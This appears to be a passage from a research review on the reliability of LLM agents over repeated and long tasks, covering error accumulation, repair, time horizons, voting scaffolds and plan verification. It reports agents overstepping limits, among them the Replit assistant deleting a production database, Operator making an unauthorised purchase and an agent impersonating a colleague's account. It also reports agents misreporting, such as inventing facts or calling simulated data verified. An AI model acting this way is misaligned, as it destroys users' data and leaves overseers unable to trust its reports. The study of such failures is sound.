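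Depending on the model, pass@3 was between 23% and 37% and pass^3 between 10% and 29%. Many failures followed the same pattern. Agents took the right route 92% of the time when the check allowed the next analysis, but only 19% of the time when it did not. In 174 cases, an agent correctly recorded that the check had failed but still ran the forbidden analysis. In 18 tasks, the right response to an unstable process was to take a different route, but agents computed the indices in 216 of 234 first attempts.

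An agent that behaves like this is highly consistent but wrong. On the server, it would run the check, record that the new backup is damaged, and delete the old one.

The scoring is strict because it counts running a forbidden analysis as an error even if the agent leaves the result out of its report. Human experts read a sample of reports from 11 of the agents and estimated that in 47% of those written after a failed check, the agent acted on invalid evidence (95% interval 31% to 61%). The error rate under the strict scoring was 81%.

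Peng and colleagues also told the agents that stopping for a good reason would count as completing the task. GPT-6 Astra then took the right route after a failed check 79% of the time, up from 23%, but its accuracy when it should have continued fell from 82% to 67%. Claude Fable 5.1 improved from 17% to 44% after failed checks and stayed at 81% when it should have continued. Twelve of the 13 models remained below 50% after failed checks, so an assumption that the task had to be finished cannot fully explain their errors.

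### Is reliability only capability under another name?

A perfect agent always succeeds, so it is perfectly consistent and can truthfully express complete confidence in every result. One might therefore argue that reliability needs no separate study, because agents will become more reliable as they become more capable.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only at the limit, and that current agents are still far from it. Below the limit, two agents with the same success rate can be very different to work with, like the first and last agents in the 70% table.

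The more often an agent repeats its work, the closer it must be to the limit. If s is the average success rate, pass^k is always at least 1 − k × (1 − s). With a success rate of 99%, pass^3 is at least 97% however the failures are spread across tasks, but over 100 repetitions the spread makes a large difference. An agent with a 99% chance of success on every task completes all 100 attempts at a given task only 37% of the time, whereas one that always fails at one task in a hundred, and never at the others, has a pass^100 of 99%.

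So the objection is right about small numbers of repetitions and very capable agents, but reliability and average success are still different quantities. Better general training might improve both, so reliability may not need separate work. *New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan on their results, argues that agents acting alone in high-stakes settings need success rates between 99.9% and 99.999% before reliability stops being a concern. They expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track. Extending the recent trend in a straight line would give perfect reliability in about three years, but they do not believe the trend is linear. The study's results cannot settle whether agents are on track, because they do not show how hard it is to go from 99% to 99.9%.

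### Severity and supervision

Two agents that fail equally often can do very different amounts of harm. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two agents that manage files, each successful 80% of the time. One sometimes puts a document in the wrong folder, and the other sometimes deletes documents permanently.

Their safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

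where a minor violation has severity 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1. An agent with minor violations in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent with serious violations in 1% of tasks. This would be reasonable if four misplaced files were as bad as one destroyed database, but few owners of a database would agree. Rabanser and colleagues are aware that averages can hide rare disasters. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in it as a separate problem.

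The harm also depends on whether a person reviews the agent's actions before they take effect. If a reviewer catches nine out of ten bad deletions on the server and approves the good ones, the average value of deleting at once rises from −1 to 8, before counting the reviewer's time. This is why programmers can benefit from a coding assistant that often makes mistakes. But a reviewer who sees only the command knows no more about the new backup than the agent does, and will approve the same bad deletions.

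### Incidents with deployed agents

In 2025, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database against its instructions. Treating a language model as a useful policy rests on five assumptions. The deletion went through, so the second assumption held, that the scaffold can read the model's command and the environment permits it. The fifth assumption, that a likely continuation is a good action, failed. If the scaffold had dropped the instruction from the prompt, the first assumption, that the prompt holds everything that matters, failed too.

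In the same year, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, spent $31 on a dozen eggs without the user's confirmation. The fifth assumption failed here as well, since the agent made an unauthorised purchase. This failure is similar in kind to the earlier one, in which a company lost its live data, but the loss here was $31.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that their measures could have revealed both weaknesses before release, for example by testing whether an agent still obeys a ban on deletion when the instructions are reworded. This is plausible, but they did not run these tests on the Replit assistant or on Operator. An agent that breaks such a ban once in a thousand tasks would probably pass a test of 26 tasks run five times each.

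They also describe a failure at Air Canada in which a customer, rather than the software, took the harmful action. The airline's chatbot told a man that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after his journey, so he bought a full-price ticket to a family funeral. The airline then refused the refund because its policy did not allow claims after travel. Whatever software the chatbot used, it wrongly predicted what an action would achieve. The fourth assumption fails in this way, when text that sounds right is treated as an accurate account of how the world works. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own statements, but a tribunal rejected this and ordered Air Canada to pay damages.

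## From one step to a long task: how errors accumulate and are repaired

In a long task, each step starts from whatever the earlier steps left behind, so a mistake at step 3 can still do harm at step 80. An agent that repeats a short task doesn't have this problem because it starts afresh each time.

The simplest estimate of the damage assumes that a task has N steps, that the agent gets each one right with probability p, and that a single mistake ruins the task. Then

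chance of success = pᴺ

With p = 0.99, the chance falls below one half at 69 steps. Solving for N gives the *horizon* H, the number of steps at which the chance of success has dropped to a chosen level s:

H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

When s is one half and p is close to 1, H is roughly 0.69 ÷ (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon.

| Accuracy per step | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
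|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 steps | 2.1 steps |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. Doubling the horizon from one step to two requires raising accuracy per step by 21 percentage points, from 50% to 71%. Doubling it from 64 steps to 128 requires raising accuracy by about half a point, from 98.9% to 99.5%. The second improvement would be hard to notice on a test of single steps.

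The formula depends on four premises: accuracy is the same at every step, errors are independent, nothing repairs them, and every step is necessary. Real agents violate all four, and some violations raise the chance of success above the formula's estimate while others lower it.

### Accuracy that falls along the way

To test whether models stay accurate over a long task, Sinha and colleagues removed most other sources of error. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge.

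All but the smallest models in the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families got the first step right almost every time, even though they had to answer without reasoning first. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes, which corresponds to an average accuracy of at most 95.5% per step. The models could look up numbers or add them almost perfectly when they did only one of the two, but they had trouble keeping the total up to date.

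Two possible causes were the growing length of the prompt and the model's own earlier mistakes. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

When the history contained no errors, the largest models that answered directly, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100, so length alone did not cause their errors. But their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning* and suggest that it comes from training models to produce likely continuations. A text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum, and a record of one hasty deletion is likely to continue with more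 hasty actions.

Qwen3 models did not show the effect when they could reason at length before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce the right answer instead of the likely continuation. The scaffold also removed the models' earlier reasoning from the prompt, which they suggest may also have helped. But this experiment covered only one family of reasoning models. Prompting Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not remove the effect, and asking models to recheck their totals gave mixed results.

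Showing a model only the most recent turns did help. This works here because the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past. On the server, the same method could hide the result of the backup check from the model.

Reasoning also let models complete longer tasks in one turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the simple formula, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

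Self-conditioning is harder to measure in ordinary agent tasks, where it is often unclear which steps were wrong. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three benchmarks and judged that something similar had happened in 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% of those in a simulated shop and 48% of those in a simulated household.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites two more measurements. When GPT-4 edited files with a scaffold called SWE-agent, its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. This drop is weak evidence that one error causes another, because difficult edits are more likely to fail both times. The second measurement compared repeated runs by the same model on the same task. After one tool call that departed from the usual path, the next was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it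 too.

### Does success fall faster than the formula predicts?

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) report in *Beyond pass@1* that long tasks fail more often than pᴺ predicts, as one might expect if mistakes lead to more mistakes. They ran ten open-weight models 23,392 times on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing. The shortest tasks take a person up to 5 minutes and the longest take 2 hours or more.

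Their main example is Qwen3 30B, which solved 75.8% of the short tasks. They treat the long tasks, which take a person between 30 minutes and 2 hours, as about four times the length of the short ones. The formula then predicts a success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33%, on the long tasks, but the model solved 22.2%.

The study's own averages suggest the opposite. The ten models solved an average of 76.3% of short tasks. If a long task were equivalent to four independent short ones, they would solve 0.763⁴, or 34%, of the long tasks, but they solved 50.5%. Making the prediction separately for each model and then averaging is fairer and gives 46%. Eight of the ten models did better than their own prediction. The factor of four is also too small, since the shortest "long" task takes six times as long as the longest "short" one, and a larger factor would lower the predictions further. On the longest tasks,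 the models averaged 52.1%.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can explain the slow decline. Suppose an agent makes no errors on half its tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half, so its average accuracy per step is 99%. Over 69 steps it succeeds 62% of the time, whereas the formula predicts 50%. Over 690 steps it succeeds 50% of the time, whereas the formula predicts 0.1%. The same number of mistakes can ruin fewer tasks when they are concentrated in fewer runs, so self-conditioning is compatible with a slow decline in the average.

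Khanal and colleagues also report that GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing its first subtask in 1% of short runs and 25% of very long ones. They take this as evidence that one error leads to another. But errors have little time to build up before the first subtask is complete, so the long tasks may have been harder from the start.

Human working time is a poor measure of how many steps a task needs. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while programming tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. Between the shortest and longest tasks, the average score with partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in programming, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, leaves open whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

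### Counting the steps that matter

Counting an agent's actions can overstate the length of a task, because an agent that fails repeatedly can take 80 actions on a task that needs 20. At 99% accuracy per step, multiplying the per-step accuracies gives a success rate of 82% for 20 steps and 45% for 80, although the task has not changed.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, therefore measure a task's length by the smallest number of useful actions that would complete it. In their example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions, however many more an agent actually takes. Across more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude agents, they found no common length at which performance broke down. A robot agent could fail completely at three actions in sequence, while web agents remained robust at a similar number.

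Many of an agent's steps also do no lasting harm if they go wrong. Listing the wrong folder on the server wastes a few seconds, but deleting the wrong file may lose the data.

### Clean, contaminated and failed

To allow for repair, Wang, Wen and colleagues use a model with three states. A run is *clean* if it contains no active error, *contaminated* if it contains an error that can still be repaired, and *failed* if the damage is permanent. At each step, the run moves between these states with fixed probabilities.

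| Condition now | Clean next | Contaminated next | Failed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 − q | q | 0 |
| Contaminated | r | 1 − r − b | b |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Here q is the chance at each step that an error enters, r the chance that it is repaired and b the chance that it becomes permanent. For example, with q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, about 10% of runs avoid permanent failure for 100 steps without repair, and about 60% do when r = 0.25.

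An error ends in repair with probability r ÷ (r + b). Suppose errors enter at 1% of steps and nine in ten are repaired before they do lasting harm, as happens when r is 0.9 and b is 0.1. Permanent damage then begins at about 0.1% of steps, and the task length at which half the runs succeed rises from about 69 steps to about 690, the same gain as if the agent made a tenth as many errors.

But some errors cause failure immediately, before they can be repaired. For example, deleting the last good backup takes the server straight from clean to failed, a transition that has probability zero in the table. If errors occur at 1% of steps and one in twenty causes immediate failure, the half-success point cannot exceed about 1,390 steps, even if every other error is repaired.

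### Where errors enter

Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and then sent the question to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply, and it never checked whom it had written to. Almost the whole run was contaminated.

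They looked for the same pattern in 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on research questions. The first error that led to the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through the run, and its effect became visible much later. In 42% of the runs, this error was a wrong decision made despite adequate information, and in 26% it was a fact or result that an agent had invented.

In 68 of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the final failure. In 41 of those, the evidence was in an agent's prompt but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. When agents did respond to a problem, they usually made a new plan that kept the same false belief, so the problem came back, and no response fully removed the error.

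The study included only failed runs, so it does not show that r is zero for these systems. A run in which the agents repaired their error would probably have succeeded and therefore been excluded.

For each run, Wang, Wen and colleagues also recorded which safeguards could have detected the error and reached the affected part of the system.

| Safeguard | Runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% |
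| Goals and limits fixed in writing at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% |
| A rule for stopping when progress stalls | 40% |
| A record of where each stored fact came from | 38% |

Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated it. Giving agents a notepad to save notes for later is not a general remedy either. In the study by Khanal and colleagues, it improved no model's score on the longer tasks and lowered the scores of six of the ten models.

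These percentages are judgements that the language model Claude made from recordings of the runs. Nobody reran the agents with the safeguards in place. In the runs where a human had labelled the decisive mistake, Claude's choice of the first error was within one step of that label 59% of the time. Almost none of the runs changed anything outside the test environment, so the study provides little evidence about errors that are hard to undo.

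The software around the agents caused some of the failures. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the program that directed the agents. In 25 of those runs, the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

In the runs collected by Wang, Bai and colleagues, planning errors and memory failures, such as forgetting a constraint, became more dominant as tasks grew longer. They conclude that larger models alone will not be enough, and that agents also need better methods for planning, memory and control during a task.

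### Two pessimistic arguments

Researchers worried about errors in long tasks before language-model agents existed. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed a policy that imitates an expert and errs with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters. Its first error may lead to a situation that does not appear in the records of the expert's behaviour. In the worst case, the policy then errs at every remaining step.

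In a task of 20 steps with ε = 0.01, the expected number of wrong steps is then at most 0.01 × (20 + 19 + … + 1), or 2.1. In a task of 40 steps, the limit is 8.2, because it grows roughly with the square of the task's length. A policy that recovered from each error at once would average 0.2 wrong steps in the shorter task and 0.4 in the longer one.

The square is an upper limit on the number of wrong steps, not the chance of a flawless run. It also depends on the policy having learned only from situations the expert encountered. Reinforcement learning on an agent's own runs gives the agent practice in the situations its errors create.

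Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, applied a similar argument to language models in a 2023 debate, calling them "doomed" on one of his slides. If each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. For an answer of 10,000 tokens to have at least an even chance of being correct, e would have to be below about 0.00007.

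The mathematics is right, but "outside" can mean two things. If it means that the model has written something false, e is an ordinary error rate, and the model may still notice the mistake and correct it. If it means that no correct answer is reachable any more, repair is impossible by definition, but e is then only the rate of unrecoverable errors. The argument doesn't rule out making that rate very small through training or better scaffolds. The decline is still exponential for any fixed e above zero, but it may matter only for outputs longer than anyone needs.

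### Measured horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured in human working time, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR times skilled people on most of the tasks, then runs each agent six times per task and fits a curve to its successes. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone.

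GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 12-hour figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks that long.

METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks. GPT-6 Astra can finish week-long tasks, which are about four doublings beyond GPT-5's horizon if a working week is 40 hours. According to Faisal, the length of the tasks that models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

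Error rates per step, repair rates or both must have improved a great deal, which the pessimistic arguments gave no reason to expect. The measurements do not show which of the two improved. The exact horizons are also less certain than the trend. When ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the estimates of human working time in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

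*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A 50% horizon is also a poor guide to high reliability. If the chance of failure were the same for every minute a task takes a person, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would reach 99% success only on tasks of up to 35 minutes. In practice, success depends less regularly on task length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on the rest.

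The progress is clearest where a program can check the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. This may be partly because an agent can use a failed test to detect and repair an error in its program, but has no comparable signal that an evaluation is poorly designed.

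### A million steps by splitting and voting

METR would not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because the work is easy to divide. But when a task can be divided, a scaffold can make very long sequences of steps reliable. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues did this for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

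They used a separate model call for each move, so no call saw earlier mistakes. For every move, the scaffold kept sampling answers until one led all others by a set number of votes, and discarded answers that looked suspicious. Suppose the samples are independent, each is right with probability p, and only one wrong answer competes with the right one. The chance that the wrong answer first gains a lead of k votes is

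x ÷ (1 + x), where x = ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ

| Chance that one sample is right | Chance that the vote is wrong, with k = 3 |
|---|---|
| 99% | about 1 in a million |
| 92% | about 1 in 1,500 |
| 60% | 23% |
| 40% | 77% |

At 99% accuracy and k = 3, there would still be about one wrong move on average in the whole puzzle, and the chance of a flawless solution would be about 34%. Increasing the required lead to four votes raises that chance to about 99%. Without voting, it would be effectively zero.

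The last row of the table shows when voting makes results worse. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such cases in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces change places. They gave the models the solution strategy, as they did for the Tower of Hanoi. With 12 or more pieces on each side, OpenAI's o4-mini got most moves right almost every time but failed on a few particular moves more than half the time, and on those moves more votes only confirmed the wrong answer. With 13 pieces on each side, splitting the task into single moves failed even though the solution has only 195 moves.

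The remedy was to give the model more context when its votes disagreed. The model predicted eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and the scaffold combined these predictions. o4-mini then solved 76% of the puzzles with 13 pieces on each side. The difficult moves differed from model to model, so a mixture of models might avoid some of them.

The million-step result therefore depended on more than voting. The rules were known, the whole state fitted in a short prompt, and the right answer was the most likely one at every step. A wrong sample also did no harm, because it was only text until the scaffold chose a move.

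In the server case, voting would not reveal the hidden state, because every sample would be based on the same message about the full disk. If the model usually deletes without checking, voting would only make that choice more likely.

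## Which guarantees can be restored, and what each one assumes

A guarantee about an agent's actions has to draw on something outside the language model, such as a formal description of the commands or a record of test runs, so a vote among the model's own answers is not enough. Researchers have tried to provide such guarantees by checking each plan, having the model write a problem for a planner to solve, verifying the policy in every state it can reach, and using samples to bound its failure rate.

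### Checking a plan before running it

The simplest method puts a checker between the language model and the world. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes an early version, called LLM-Modulo. The language model writes a plan and critics test it. If a critic finds a fault, the scaffold adds the criticism to the prompt and the model tries again. A critic can be a person or a program such as the validator VAL.

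If the checker is sound, every plan it accepts is valid according to the checker's model, however bad the language model is. Whether it accepts any plan depends on the language model. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) attributes the soundness of the whole system to its critics (the checkers), and its completeness to the language model's ability to generate the relevant candidate plans.

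Pass@k is the chance of getting at least one valid plan in k tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, this chance is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so p = 0.3 gives 83% after five tries and 97% after ten. *The 4/δ Bound* (2025), an analysis of loops between a model and a verifier, also assumes that the chance of progress stays the same. If p is zero on some tasks, more tries at those tasks don't help.

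Telling a model what is wrong with its output can help more than having it try again from scratch. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), four language models translated plain-language descriptions into SysML v2, a formal language for engineering designs. On the first attempt, 309 of 604 translations followed the language's rules. After the scaffold returned the checker's errors to the models for repair, all 604 did. But a check of this kind would also pass a translation that follows the rules and describes the wrong machine.

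A language model makes a poor checker. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, warns that models both accept wrong solutions and reject right ones. Suppose a checker accepts every valid plan and a share f of invalid ones, and the scaffold retries until it accepts something. The share of accepted plans that are invalid is then

(1 − p) × f ÷ (p + (1 − p) × f)

With f = 0.05, this is 5% when p is 0.5 but 31% when p is 0.1, so acceptance is least reliable on the hardest tasks.

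A checker for the server could enforce a single rule, that the agent may delete the old backup only after a check has reported the new one sound. This doesn't require a model of everything the server does. No output of the language model can then lose the data by deleting the old backup, provided that the check is accurate, the new backup stays sound afterwards, and `rm` deletes only the file it names. The rule doesn't make the agent run the check, so the disk may stay full. It also doesn't prevent other failures, such as breaking a scheduled job that reads the old backup.

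### Letting the language model write the problem

A language model can write the formal model and leave a planner to search for the plan. In 2023, Guan and colleagues had GPT-4 write PDDL for 41 actions in three domains, including a household robot. GPT-4 wrote one action at a time and kept a list of the facts it had defined. It then went through all the actions again with the full list, because it might not list the fact that furniture can be closed until it described the action of opening it.

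A validator found syntax errors, and people found factual ones, such as missing effects. They did not need to know PDDL, because GPT-4 translated its models into English and their corrections back into PDDL. With the corrected models, a planner solved 48 difficult tasks. Each correction to an action applied to every later plan, whereas a person who checks plans has to look at each one.

Guan and colleagues also used the corrected models to check plans written by a language model. This made it easier to include requests such as heating a potato before mashing it, which a classical planner would need extra facts to represent. Feedback from these checks improved the plans on average, but the language model's planning ability still limited the results.

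*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) removed the human corrections. A language model turns a request into PDDL, a planner tries to solve it, and a validator reports errors. The model then chooses a specialised prompt for repairing the fault, and can take up to four such steps. The table shows success rates on 50 problems per task, averaged over three runs.

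| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Blocks, disguised names | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Logistics, disguised names | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| Trip planning | 5.3% | 3.3% | 98.4% | 98.0% |

The planner helped GPT-5.4 a lot on the first four tasks but barely helped Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4's scores without the planner are surprisingly low, given that the older GPT-5 solved more than half of the much larger problems set by Corrêa and colleagues. The scores are also somewhat uncertain because another language model graded the plans. Across three gradings of the same GPT-5.4 plans, the success rate on a task varied by an average of 6.8 points without the planner and 3.7 points with it.

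On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, using the planner lowered the scores of Google's models. With very long corridors, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 76% to 68% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 78% to 20%. A sound planner returns only valid plans, so such failures must come from the PDDL, a search that finds no plan, or the grading.

### A valid plan for the wrong problem

In trip planning, a plan can be valid and still count as wrong. The benchmark counts a travel day as a day in both cities, but La Malfa and colleagues found that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only in the departure city. A planner given the models' version of the problem can return an itinerary that satisfies it but has the wrong number of days in each city. They consider the benchmark's wording ambiguous, so the error is not due to the models alone.

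A planner proves that a plan reaches a specified goal from a specified initial state, using specified actions. If the language model writes down the initial state, an action or the goal incorrectly, the proof is still correct, but it applies to a different problem from the user's. Suppose a user asks the agent to free some disk space without risking any data, and the translation keeps only the goal of freeing disk space. The shortest valid plan is then to delete the old backup without checking whether that is safe. A better planner would not help, because the check would add a step that contributes nothing to the written goal.

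Jiang, Huang and colleagues measured such translation errors in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026), using problems with up to 100 blocks. They supplied the rules and had models translate each initial state and goal. When the planner ran out of time, they counted a translation as a success if it exactly matched the correct one. Gemini 3 Flash was right every time, even with 100 blocks, but when it wrote the plans itself, its success rate had fallen to 20% or less by 30 blocks.

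An older model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, got 30% of the 100-block problems right. In an analysis of its errors, 57% of the outputs left out goals and 64% added facts to the initial state. A missing goal can leave part of the task undone, and an invented fact can make a plan depend on something false. When the scaffold gave the same model one sentence at a time, its success rate on the 100-block problems rose to 100%.

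Short descriptions can also stand for huge problems. One sentence can describe 10,000 blocks with every even-numbered block in a single stack, but the same description in PDDL takes tens of thousands of lines. Jiang and colleagues therefore had models write a short program that generates the PDDL. This was more accurate in nearly all their domains, and the amount of reasoning required did not grow with the size of the problem. But an error in such a program can affect every line it generates.

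### Writing a simulator as well

*TESS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to households that the agent cannot see in full. GPT-4.1 first turns the instruction into conditions such as "the mug is on the table". It then suggests where to look until the agent has seen every object named in the conditions. It has also written Python functions for each type of action that test whether the action is possible and compute its result. A search program uses these functions to find a plan.

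In VirtualHome, this agent completed 85.1% of tasks with familiar objects and 71.4% of tasks with unfamiliar ones. Reflexion, which had the same partial view and used the same model to choose actions directly, completed 59.0% and 36.0%. In ALFWorld, another text-based household simulator, TESS completed 96.4% of tasks in familiar settings and 98.5% in unfamiliar ones.

The translated goals were right 96% of the time. Replacing them with the correct goals raised overall success only from 80% to 82%, so most failures had other causes, such as the simulator, the exploration or the 500-step limit on the search.

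Xu and colleagues write that, with a reliable world model, their approach can in theory guarantee correct and optimal plans. The plans are guaranteed to be correct relative to the simulator, but the search they ran does not guarantee that they are optimal. It allows three more steps for each unmet condition, which can be an overestimate. It also lets the language model discard actions that seem unreasonable but might be necessary. They acknowledge that the method does not handle actions with uncertain effects or a world that changes by itself, and that it cannot explicitly detect an impossible task.

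### Verifying the policy itself

Plan checkers and planners do not examine the language model's own behaviour. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) examines it directly, for policies whose prompt describes only the current state. The method requires a complete model of the environment, including the probability of every outcome.

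1. Write the initial state as a prompt, query the language model, and parse its answer into an action.
2. Look up the states that this action can lead to, with their probabilities.
3. Repeat both steps for every new state until no new ones appear.

The result is a *Markov chain*, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. No choices remain, because the policy has made them all. If x(s) is the chance of ever reaching a bad state from state s, then

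x(s) = the sum of P(s′ | s) × x(s′) over all next states s′

with x equal to 1 in the bad states and 0 wherever they are out of reach. A program called Storm solves these equations together. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) explains the advantage over simulation: Storm computes the probability from the whole chain, up to a small numerical error, whereas a simulation estimates it from a sample of paths.

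One test was Frozen Lake, a four-by-four grid with four holes in the ice. The agent starts in one corner and has to fetch a frisbee from the opposite one. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 1/3 and slides to each side with probability 1/3. Suppose it tries to move left from square 6, which has a hole on its left. It may fall in, slide up to square 2 or slide down to square 10, so x(6) = (1 + x(2) + x(10)) ÷ 3.

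| Policy | Chance of falling into the water | States reached |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0.98 | 17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 17 |
| Gemma 3n | 0.96 | 17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.96 | 17 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 4 |
| Baseline trained by reinforcement learning | 0.18 | 14 |

Under the same equations, an agent that chose directions at random would fall in with probability 0.99, so four of the language models did little better than chance. The policy most likely to reach the frisbee would fall in with probability 3/17, or about 0.18, so the baseline was about as good as possible.

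Mistral's perfect safety score is misleading. The shortest route to the frisbee takes six moves and passes through seven squares, so Mistral's policy, which can reach only four states, never gets there. Its chain has four states and ten transitions, exactly what a policy that always answers "up" would produce. That policy would push against the top edge forever and drift left and right along the top row, where there are no holes. Stopping on the server is safe in the same way. A second query, for the probability of reaching the frisbee, would have exposed the problem by returning zero.

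The scores matter less than the conditions of the proof, because the language models were small and are now old. Gross and colleagues fixed the random seeds so that each prompt always got the same answer. A service whose answers vary with the number of other users would break this condition. Changing the seed, prompt or model version would produce a different policy.

Getting an answer for every state is also slow. DeepSeek-R1 took more than four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake, and in a simple stock-market game it reached the five-hour limit before finishing. If the agent uses its history, the model has to answer for every possible history. With ten possible observations at each step, there are 10²⁰ histories of 20 steps.

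*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a method that doesn't query the model. The designer specifies the system's states in advance, including facts such as whether the user has logged in, and assumes that the language model might output any action. A property that holds whatever the model outputs will hold for any model and any prompt. The rule about checking before deleting is one such property, provided the scaffold enforces it. The method can't guarantee that the agent eventually frees some space, because the model might do nothing.

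### What a run of successes supports

A team that has no model of the environment can still test the agent. If it fails with probability r, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The 0.05 changes with the confidence level. At 90% confidence it becomes 0.10, and *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that about 45 clean runs are then enough to support a failure rate below 5%.

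| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a billion | About 3 billion |

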